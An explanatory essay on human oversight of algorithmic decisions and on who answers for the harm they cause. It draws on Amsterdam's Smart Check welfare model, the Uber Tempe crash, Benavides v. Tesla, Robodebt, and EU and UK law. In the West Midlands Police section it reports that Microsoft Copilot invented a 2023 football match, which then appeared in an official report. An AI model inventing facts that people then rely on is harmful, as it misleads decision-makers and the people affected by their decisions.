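Amsterdam is a rare example of a city that tested a tool, disliked the results and dropped it. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged some for investigation. Caseworkers had previously done this first screening. Because an investigation can involve home visits and checks of bank statements, the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with real errors.

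*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after the tool flags an application. One employee checks whether the application merits investigation, another investigates it, and a third makes the final decision. The entry also mentions training and instructions against automation bias.

The city tested the model before relying on any of this. It ran Smart Check on past applications and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists obtained the first model's error rates by nationality:

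| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the last. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens the gap on another. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear a similar burden of needless investigations.

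These rates also imply that the model was weak. It flagged about 44% of the Dutch applications that merited investigation and 59% of the non-Dutch ones, for a d′ of roughly 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. It was about equally poor at identifying which applications merited investigation in both groups, but its threshold for flagging an applicant was lower for non-Dutch applicants.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Data scientists then gave some past cases more weight in the model's training and others less. The nationality gap almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

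Neither result held in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with errors. It was now biased against Dutch nationals and against women, who were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. In November 2023, the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, which had cost roughly 500,000 euros plus 35,000 for consultants.

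The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags but would not have removed the new bias as easily.

Pulitzer Center reports that a person was to review each application alongside the model during the pilot. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on their earlier results, and a change in who applied could explain some of the difference. Having caseworkers independently screen a random sample of applications during the pilot would have shown whether it did.

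The published figures also measure the model's flags, not the work of the employee who checked them first, so they can't show how many needless investigations that employee prevented. Amsterdam had good evidence for stopping the model but little evidence about whether the employee's review worked.

### Testing reviewers at work

An override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but says little by itself. Here are three reviewers who each override 10 of 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong:

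| Reviewer | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 30 |

All three have an override rate of 1%, so the office needs to know which overrides were right to tell A from C. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since it may follow a software update or a new manager.

Blind re-review is the easiest way to measure whether human review improves decisions. An experienced colleague decides the file again without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. In the example with 59 errors, the reviewer made 59 overrides, so a colleague could recheck all of them and find that only 10 were correct. The 10 errors she missed are harder to find because they are among 941 accepted recommendations, and a random tenth of those files would contain about one.

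Re-review measures whether colleagues agree, but they can share a mistake. Amsterdam admitted that its label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. An office should have two people independently re-decide some of the same files to see how often they agree. If they disagree on 10% of cases, the office can't use their verdicts to measure a false alarm rate of 1%.

Seeded errors, the made-up test files that the EDPS suggests, let the office measure hits directly because it knows which files are wrong. The office needs many of them to estimate a reviewer's hit rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate is about 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%.

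Seeded errors also need to be rare, or the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches real ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If one file in 100 is a seeded error and a reviewer checks 42 files a day, she will need about 240 working days to see 100 of them. Ten reviewers together would need about 24 days, but each would see only about ten errors, which is enough to judge the review procedure but not each person. The errors should also resemble the tool's real ones, because a reviewer who spots an absurd income figure may still miss a flatmate's rent.

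Following up on outcomes shows whether a decision was correct, not just whether a colleague agreed with it. Later payslips can confirm that a claimant had been working. Successful appeals reveal some errors, but only among people who appealed. Some outcomes can't be observed, such as whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that a bank refused. To find out, a bank could approve a small random sample of borderline applicants, with limits on how much it and they could lose.

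An office can compare all three arrangements by randomly assigning files to caseworkers alone, the tool alone or caseworkers with the tool. It can delay the decisions from taking effect until a panel has settled the right answers. If errors are rare, the comparison needs many files. For example, reliably detecting a fall in errors from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 files in each group. Small councils that use the same tool could pool their files, or use a set with extra known errors and then adjust the results to the real error rate.

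The results can also go into the monthly note that reviewers get about their overrides. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were correct, so they could not learn when to trust either.

### Whether a checklist can show that oversight works

Regulators will face the same measurement problem when they enforce Article 14 of the AI Act. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for instance, that the overseer has been trained on automation bias and that a stop button exists. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect and correctly override bad outputs.

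A checklist takes little effort and can catch real failures, such as a missing stop button. But the office in the opening example could pass every check and still be adding 39 errors per 1,000 files. A checklist can also keep growing as auditors add items on skills, shift lengths and screen design. Empirical tests measure whether review improves decisions, but they require expertise in studying people, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests after updates or staff changes.

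Some duties are difficult to test. An auditor can verify that a caseworker attended a course on automation bias, but can't easily verify that she "remains aware" of it at work. Fairness is hard to test because it has several conflicting definitions, as Amsterdam found. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choices after the fact. Small firms might instead avoid AI altogether because they can't tell what the law requires.

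They suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. The stakes seem a better basis for deciding when to test. A system that can cut off someone's income should be tested even if its paperwork is perfect, because an ineffective review would also produce good paperwork. For lower stakes, a checklist and a yearly recheck of overrides may be enough.

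### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them, yet the policies make it acceptable for governments to adopt flawed or controversial tools because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. He also argues that when something goes wrong, the frontline worker gets the blame instead of the agency and the supplier who chose the tool.

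Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply is that people fail under particular conditions, which organisations can change. Sterz and colleagues try to identify these with their four conditions for effective oversight. In a 2023 article, Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, with "institutionalised distrust" that includes limits on their power and a duty to give reasons. These replies are stronger answers to the claim that oversight cannot work than to the claim that weak oversight gives cover to bad systems, because an agency that promises to improve its review later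 already has that cover.

Another reply is that involving a person has value beyond accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. A claimant may value being able to explain herself to someone even if the decision stays the same. That is a good reason to give her a hearing, but it doesn't show that the official will catch the tool's errors, so an agency should not present the hearing as a safeguard against them.

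Green's demand for evidence could also block tools that are flawed but better than the people they would replace. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant who spoke to the journalists about Smart Check, asked why AI should face a higher standard than human officials. A higher standard may be justified because one faulty model can repeat the same mistake across a whole city. But his question supports applying the same tests to the existing process.

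Amsterdam gathered much of the evidence that Green asks for, but did less to get democratic approval. A council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed the project in March 2022, calling it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, and informed its elected councillors in the month the pilot was due to begin, without asking them to vote. After cancelling Smart Check, it returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own tests had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

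## Establishing who answers for the outcome

When a decision made with AI goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person closest to it, such as the caseworker who signed the letter or the driver behind the wheel. Green objects to oversight rules partly because often no one else is held responsible. Whether others should be depends on what that person knew and could have done, and on who designed the job.

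### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a caseworker accepts a tool's recommendation to stop a claimant's benefit. The tool has counted a flatmate's rent as wages, and the claimant loses her home. Four kinds of responsibility are at stake:

- Causal responsibility: whose actions helped to produce the result. These people include the supplier, the caseworker, the manager who set her workload, and even the flatmate, who paid the rent by bank transfer.
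- Moral responsibility: who deserves blame. The flatmate doesn't, because there is nothing wrong with paying rent.
- Legal responsibility: whom the law punishes or requires to put things right. The office may owe the claimant money even if nobody there behaved badly.
- Accountability: who must justify the decision to a body such as a tribunal or an auditor.

Each kind of responsibility can exist without the others. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake she could not have known about, while a company may pay compensation in a confidential settlement without explaining what happened. Software can be causally responsible for harm, but nobody can sensibly fine it or question it before a tribunal, so the other three kinds of responsibility must fall on a person or an organisation.

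### When it is fair to hold someone to account

Six conditions determine whether the caseworker can fairly answer for the decision. If one fails, someone else usually has to answer for that failure.

| Condition | What it means for the caseworker | Who answers if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | She knows that the tool can mistake transfers for wages | The supplier if it hid the weakness; the office if it knew and didn't tell her |
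| Real power to decide otherwise | She can reject the recommendation, and her decision takes effect | The managers who removed or discouraged overrides |
| Enough time | She has 25 minutes for a file that needs 25 | Whoever set the workload |
| A defined duty | Her job description states what she must check | The senior official who left it unclear |
| A record of reasons | The file shows what she saw and why she agreed | The office, unless she ignored a clear rule to keep one |
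| A body able to question her | A tribunal or auditor can demand the file and an explanation | Whoever introduced the tool without one |

The caseworker may not deserve blame if she lacked the knowledge, power or time to do better. If there is no record or no tribunal, nobody can find out whether she was careless. An office should not benefit from its own missing records, so whoever hears the claimant's appeal should assume that nobody checked unless the office can show that somebody did.

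A condition can also fail through the person's own fault. A caseworker who skipped her training can't plead ignorance. One who realised that nobody could check 120 files a day but said nothing is also partly responsible, though much less so if colleagues had lost their jobs for complaining.

The same conditions apply to her manager, who may have had no money to hire more staff. Asking who answers for the outcome at each higher level usually leads to whoever chose to use the system and could have chosen not to.

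### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 paper, "The Responsibility Gap", that for some harms this search will find nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could sufficiently predict and control it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
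3. Nobody is therefore fairly responsible for the harm that results from such behaviour.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

Whether someone is responsible depends largely on how precise the prediction in the first step has to be. The maker of a gun detector could not have predicted that it would flag one particular bag of crisps in Maryland, but could easily have predicted that it would sometimes flag harmless objects. People commonly accept that a general prediction like this is enough for responsibility. A dog owner can't tell whom a bad-tempered dog will bite, but is still to blame for letting it off the lead in a playground.

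Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, or that it matters much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about military robots in 2016, compared them with bridges, which engineers build to an accepted level of risk. Nobody deserves blame for a rare collapse if that level is reasonable and the bridge meets it, but somebody is at fault if the bridge falls short or the level was too lax. Daniel Tigard argues in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that people already hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding an answer or expecting someone to change, and that these still work when a machine is involved. Peter Königs (2022) questions why a gap would be so bad, since victims can get compensation even if nobody is to blame.

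These critics seem mostly right about the systems in cars and benefits offices. Developers generally test a fixed version and release it, so it does not learn unpredictable behaviour on the road. A supplier that lets a tool keep changing after release without monitoring it has made a choice, and can answer for it.

A more common difficulty is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When dozens of people each contribute a little to a bad outcome, each can blame somebody else. To outsiders, it can look as if nobody is responsible, but an organisation can prevent much of this problem by assigning duties in advance.

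Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) identify another problem that the critics' replies do not solve. An official may be clearly responsible for a decision but unable to explain it, because she can't find out why the tool gave an applicant a low score. The applicant then knows whom to blame but hasn't been given an explanation to challenge.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Her death shows how unevenly responsibility can fall even when investigators identify in detail what went wrong. The official accident report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

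The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, met most of the conditions for responsibility. Uber had trained her on the system's limits and banned phone use, and she told investigators that she routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. She could take over at any time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and prevent the crash. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, and looked up about one second before impact.

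But Uber had also removed several protections:

- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, without fully replacing it. In a later track test, a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.
- It programmed its software to wait one second after detecting an emergency if preventing a crash would take hard braking. The pause gave false alarms time to clear and the driver time to take over. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.
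- It cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash.
- It rarely reviewed video from the cameras that filmed its drivers.

Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company therefore knew that some drivers used their phones, even if it did not know that Vasquez did.

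Uber could also have run its tests differently. By December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, made Volvo's automatic braking available again and installed a system that alerts supervisors when a driver looks away. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software would have prevented the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt placed more emphasis on the company's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber (Insurance Journal, 2019). In Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*, he described the failures of both the driver and the software as symptoms of a deeper problem.

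Visual Expert, a consultant's website, criticises the board for singling out Vasquez in its statement of probable cause after describing many failures by Uber. The criticism is fair, because many people will read only that statement. The board could have named the driver's distraction and the company's reliance on an unsupervised driver as joint causes.

### Who faced prosecution

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A prosecutor from a neighbouring county reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. In her letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

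Vasquez was initially charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the hearing, where her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor replied that she "had one job". Her lawyers also disputed what she had been doing, saying she was looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone.

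The official findings about Uber had little direct legal effect. The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars its accident reports as evidence in claims for damages. These limits may encourage witnesses to speak openly to investigators, but they also meant that the fullest public account of Uber's part in the death came from a body that could not punish the company.

### The moral crumple zone

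The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person nearest a failure can absorb the blame for it despite having had only limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

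One test for a moral crumple zone is whether another competent person in the same position would have prevented the harm. The Xiaomi driver in Anhui took over only seconds before hitting a concrete barrier. Most people would probably have crashed too, so calling that driver the cause would fit Elish's description well. In Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg, so Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat.

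Suppose a company has 100 safety drivers working each day, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking away for a dangerously long time during a shift. The company should expect such a lapse about every ten days, even though each driver could avoid one. Vasquez was responsible for looking away, and Uber for running tests in which one person looking away could kill someone, but the criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's failure.

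### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to ask whether people had enough control over the system to make responsibility for its behaviour fair. Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more precise meaning, with two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
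- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. One reason that should have guided the car is that it must not hit people, wherever they cross. But the software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions.

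The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez understood her duty, and managers at Uber had decided to rely on a single driver. But the NTSB found that the company did not adequately recognise how inattentive its drivers might become, so it is unclear whether any manager fully understood the risk. This doesn't mean nobody was responsible, since the managers could and should have found out.

On this account, emergency braking can be under meaningful human control even though nobody approves it, provided it responds to the right dangers and its engineers understand how it works. A caseworker who signs files she has no time to read does not have meaningful control, even though she is in the loop.

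The account also has two weaknesses. Tracking does not settle whose reasons should count when commuters want a longer green light and children want a shorter wait. Because tracing requires only one suitable person, a company could meet this requirement by appointing a well-trained "responsible officer" but giving them no budget or power to stop anything. Checking the six conditions for accountability would help to expose such an appointment.

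### How a jury divided the blame between a driver and Tesla

A civil court can consider a driver's fault and a company's together, as a Florida jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's level 2 system, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the SUV and one of the two people, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

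In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, Marquette University Law School reports. The jury valued the harm at about $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled.

The victims' side argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on that kind of road, used a camera to monitor the driver, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also said Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was.

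The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sides with Tesla against the verdict in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The business group points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver assistance. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the missing features were not standard, and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause dangerous false alarms. It also warns that huge awards will discourage companies from introducing safety technology.

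The argument about false alarms has some merit, since Uber also worried about unnecessary braking. The argument about driver monitoring is weaker. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. It made that request two years before McGee reached for his phone, so the risk was well known even if few cars yet had a good remedy.

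The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), but Tesla appealed, so the verdict may still change. The victims' side defended it in September (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla again urged the appeal court to throw it out, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

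Other juries may get few chances to consider the same question. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has since settled at least four more lawsuits over Autopilot crashes.

A jury's percentages must add up to 100 because the court has to divide the damages, but moral responsibility has no fixed total. McGee could have prevented the death by watching the road, and the fact that Tesla might also have prevented it doesn't make him less responsible.

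### Robodebt and the people who could have stopped it

Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, did not use a learning machine or even a complicated formula. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a student earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year. She then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half, and correctly reported that she was earning nothing. The formula would count her as earning 500 dollars every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits. The government could demand money back from her unless she produced old payslips to disprove that figure.

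Anyone who understood the formula could see this problem, so Robodebt had no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled against the practice in individual cases. The department did not appeal those rulings and kept using the method for everyone else. A review body is of limited use if its rulings affect only the people who bring cases to it.

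The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It agreed to repay the roughly 750 million Australian dollars it had collected from about 380,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Frontline staff had little say in the method, so most of the responsibility lay with the ministers and senior officials who introduced or defended it. Holding them to account took years. In 2024, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken the civil service's code of conduct 97 times, but many had left and the code's penalties no longer applied to them. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it and reversed that decision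 only in February 2025.

### A football match that never took place

The West Midlands Police case in England involved a generative AI tool and a much faster inquiry. In October 2025, a local safety group advised Aston Villa not to give tickets to away fans for a match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group then asked the police for a written report so it could reconsider its advice. The report mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

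The official findings so far are the preliminary views of Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, in a letter to the home secretary, the minister responsible for policing. In the letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) says that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied that the force had used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee said that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

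Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report* says this error helped the police justify the ban. That is true of the later report, but the error was not in the police briefing on 16 October, when the group confirmed its original advice. Cooke suggests, however, that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds by then.

The invented match was also only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists, so removing Copilot would have prevented only that one. The report said that 5,000 Dutch police officers had dealt with disorder around an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. It also said that Maccabi fans had thrown people into a river, but the Dutch police described one Maccabi fan ending up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concludes that confirmation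 bias influenced the police's assessment.

The officers had time to check a football fixture and the power to delete the reference to it, so responsibility stays with the force. The main failures were in record-keeping and checking. Some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence team. The officer who met the Dutch police online threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, and nobody had recorded the meeting. It would have helped to require anyone who puts a statement from an AI tool into official advice to mark it as such, find an independent source for it and record who checked it.

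Such a rule would also protect leaders, who can't give a truthful account of a report if they don't know how staff produced it. Israel National News reports that Guildford repeated his denial to MPs on 6 January 2026 and later apologised to them after acknowledging that the match came from Copilot.

Responsibility for dismissing him was divided too. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *His Majesty’s Inspectorate of Constabulary publishes preliminary report into West Midlands Police* (2026) records that the home secretary had lost confidence in him but that only the local police and crime commissioner could remove him. He eventually stepped down under pressure. By then, the inspector had interviewed 20 people and obtained about 200 documents, far more than a fan who wanted to challenge the ban could have done.

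### What the law lets affected people demand

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Safeguards are still required in these cases, and for contracts and consent they must include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision.

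An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision, or by buying the score from another company. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder to avoid the article by buying scores. The case began when a woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how such scores work, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions.

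The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have nobody who could explain the refusal, because the lender could say it did not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency could say it had not refused the loan.

The same reasoning could make the supplier of a benefits tool answerable for the tool's scores. The court did not specify exactly when a decision draws strongly on a score, but it noted evidence that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A council should therefore record how often its caseworkers depart from the tool's scores, and why.

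In a 2025 case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month, the court ruled that people must receive an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify when they are necessary for a contract. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

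Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person helped make. It applies to most systems listed in Annex III, but not to those used in critical infrastructure. Someone who believes a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. It provides only an explanation, so someone who has lost a benefit still needs a separate appeal to get it back.

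Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moves further from the original GDPR by allowing most significant automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Under the British law, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. This wording is better than a test of whether a human took part at all, which a signature would satisfy. Showing that involvement was meaningful still requires evidence, and the six conditions can help identify it. For example, a caseworker who has 3.5 minutes for a file that takes ten to check is hardly involved in a meaningful way.

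### Who pays when a vehicle or product causes harm

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance much of what the courts had to work out after Tempe and Key Largo. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition. If the car prompts her to take over, her immunity lasts until a set transition period ends, and she then has a driver's responsibilities again.

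McGee would not have had this immunity, because a level 2 system still requires the driver to watch the road. The Act therefore makes it even more important for drivers to know which kind of system they are using, and it restricts marketing that could confuse them.

A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. If a vehicle breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A separate licensed operator is responsible for journeys with no user-in-charge. It is a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if this contributes to a death or serious injury. The government aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

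Under an earlier British law, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. This separates compensation from blame, much as Königs suggests, so victims can be paid without first going through a long technical dispute with a carmaker.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, which date from 1985. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless, and it changes several things that matter for AI:

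- Software counts as a product, including AI, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, from a missing security update or from the system's continued learning, as long as the product remains under its control.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
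- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The rule on learning addresses part of Matthias's worry, because a manufacturer can't escape liability merely by showing that its system learned the dangerous behaviour after the sale.

The directive would also have divided the damages in *Benavides* differently. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. If a European court found the car defective and valued the harm at the same $129 million, the victims could claim all of it from Tesla, which could then try to recover part of it from McGee. This protects victims better when the driver cannot pay. However, the directive would not give them punitive damages, so it would punish Tesla less than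 the American verdict did.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not help a claimant whose benefit stopped because a tool misread her flatmate's rent. The Commission had proposed another directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The claimant would have to rely on an appeal, national law or a GDPR claim for compensation. For any of these, she would need the file to record who decided what, and why.
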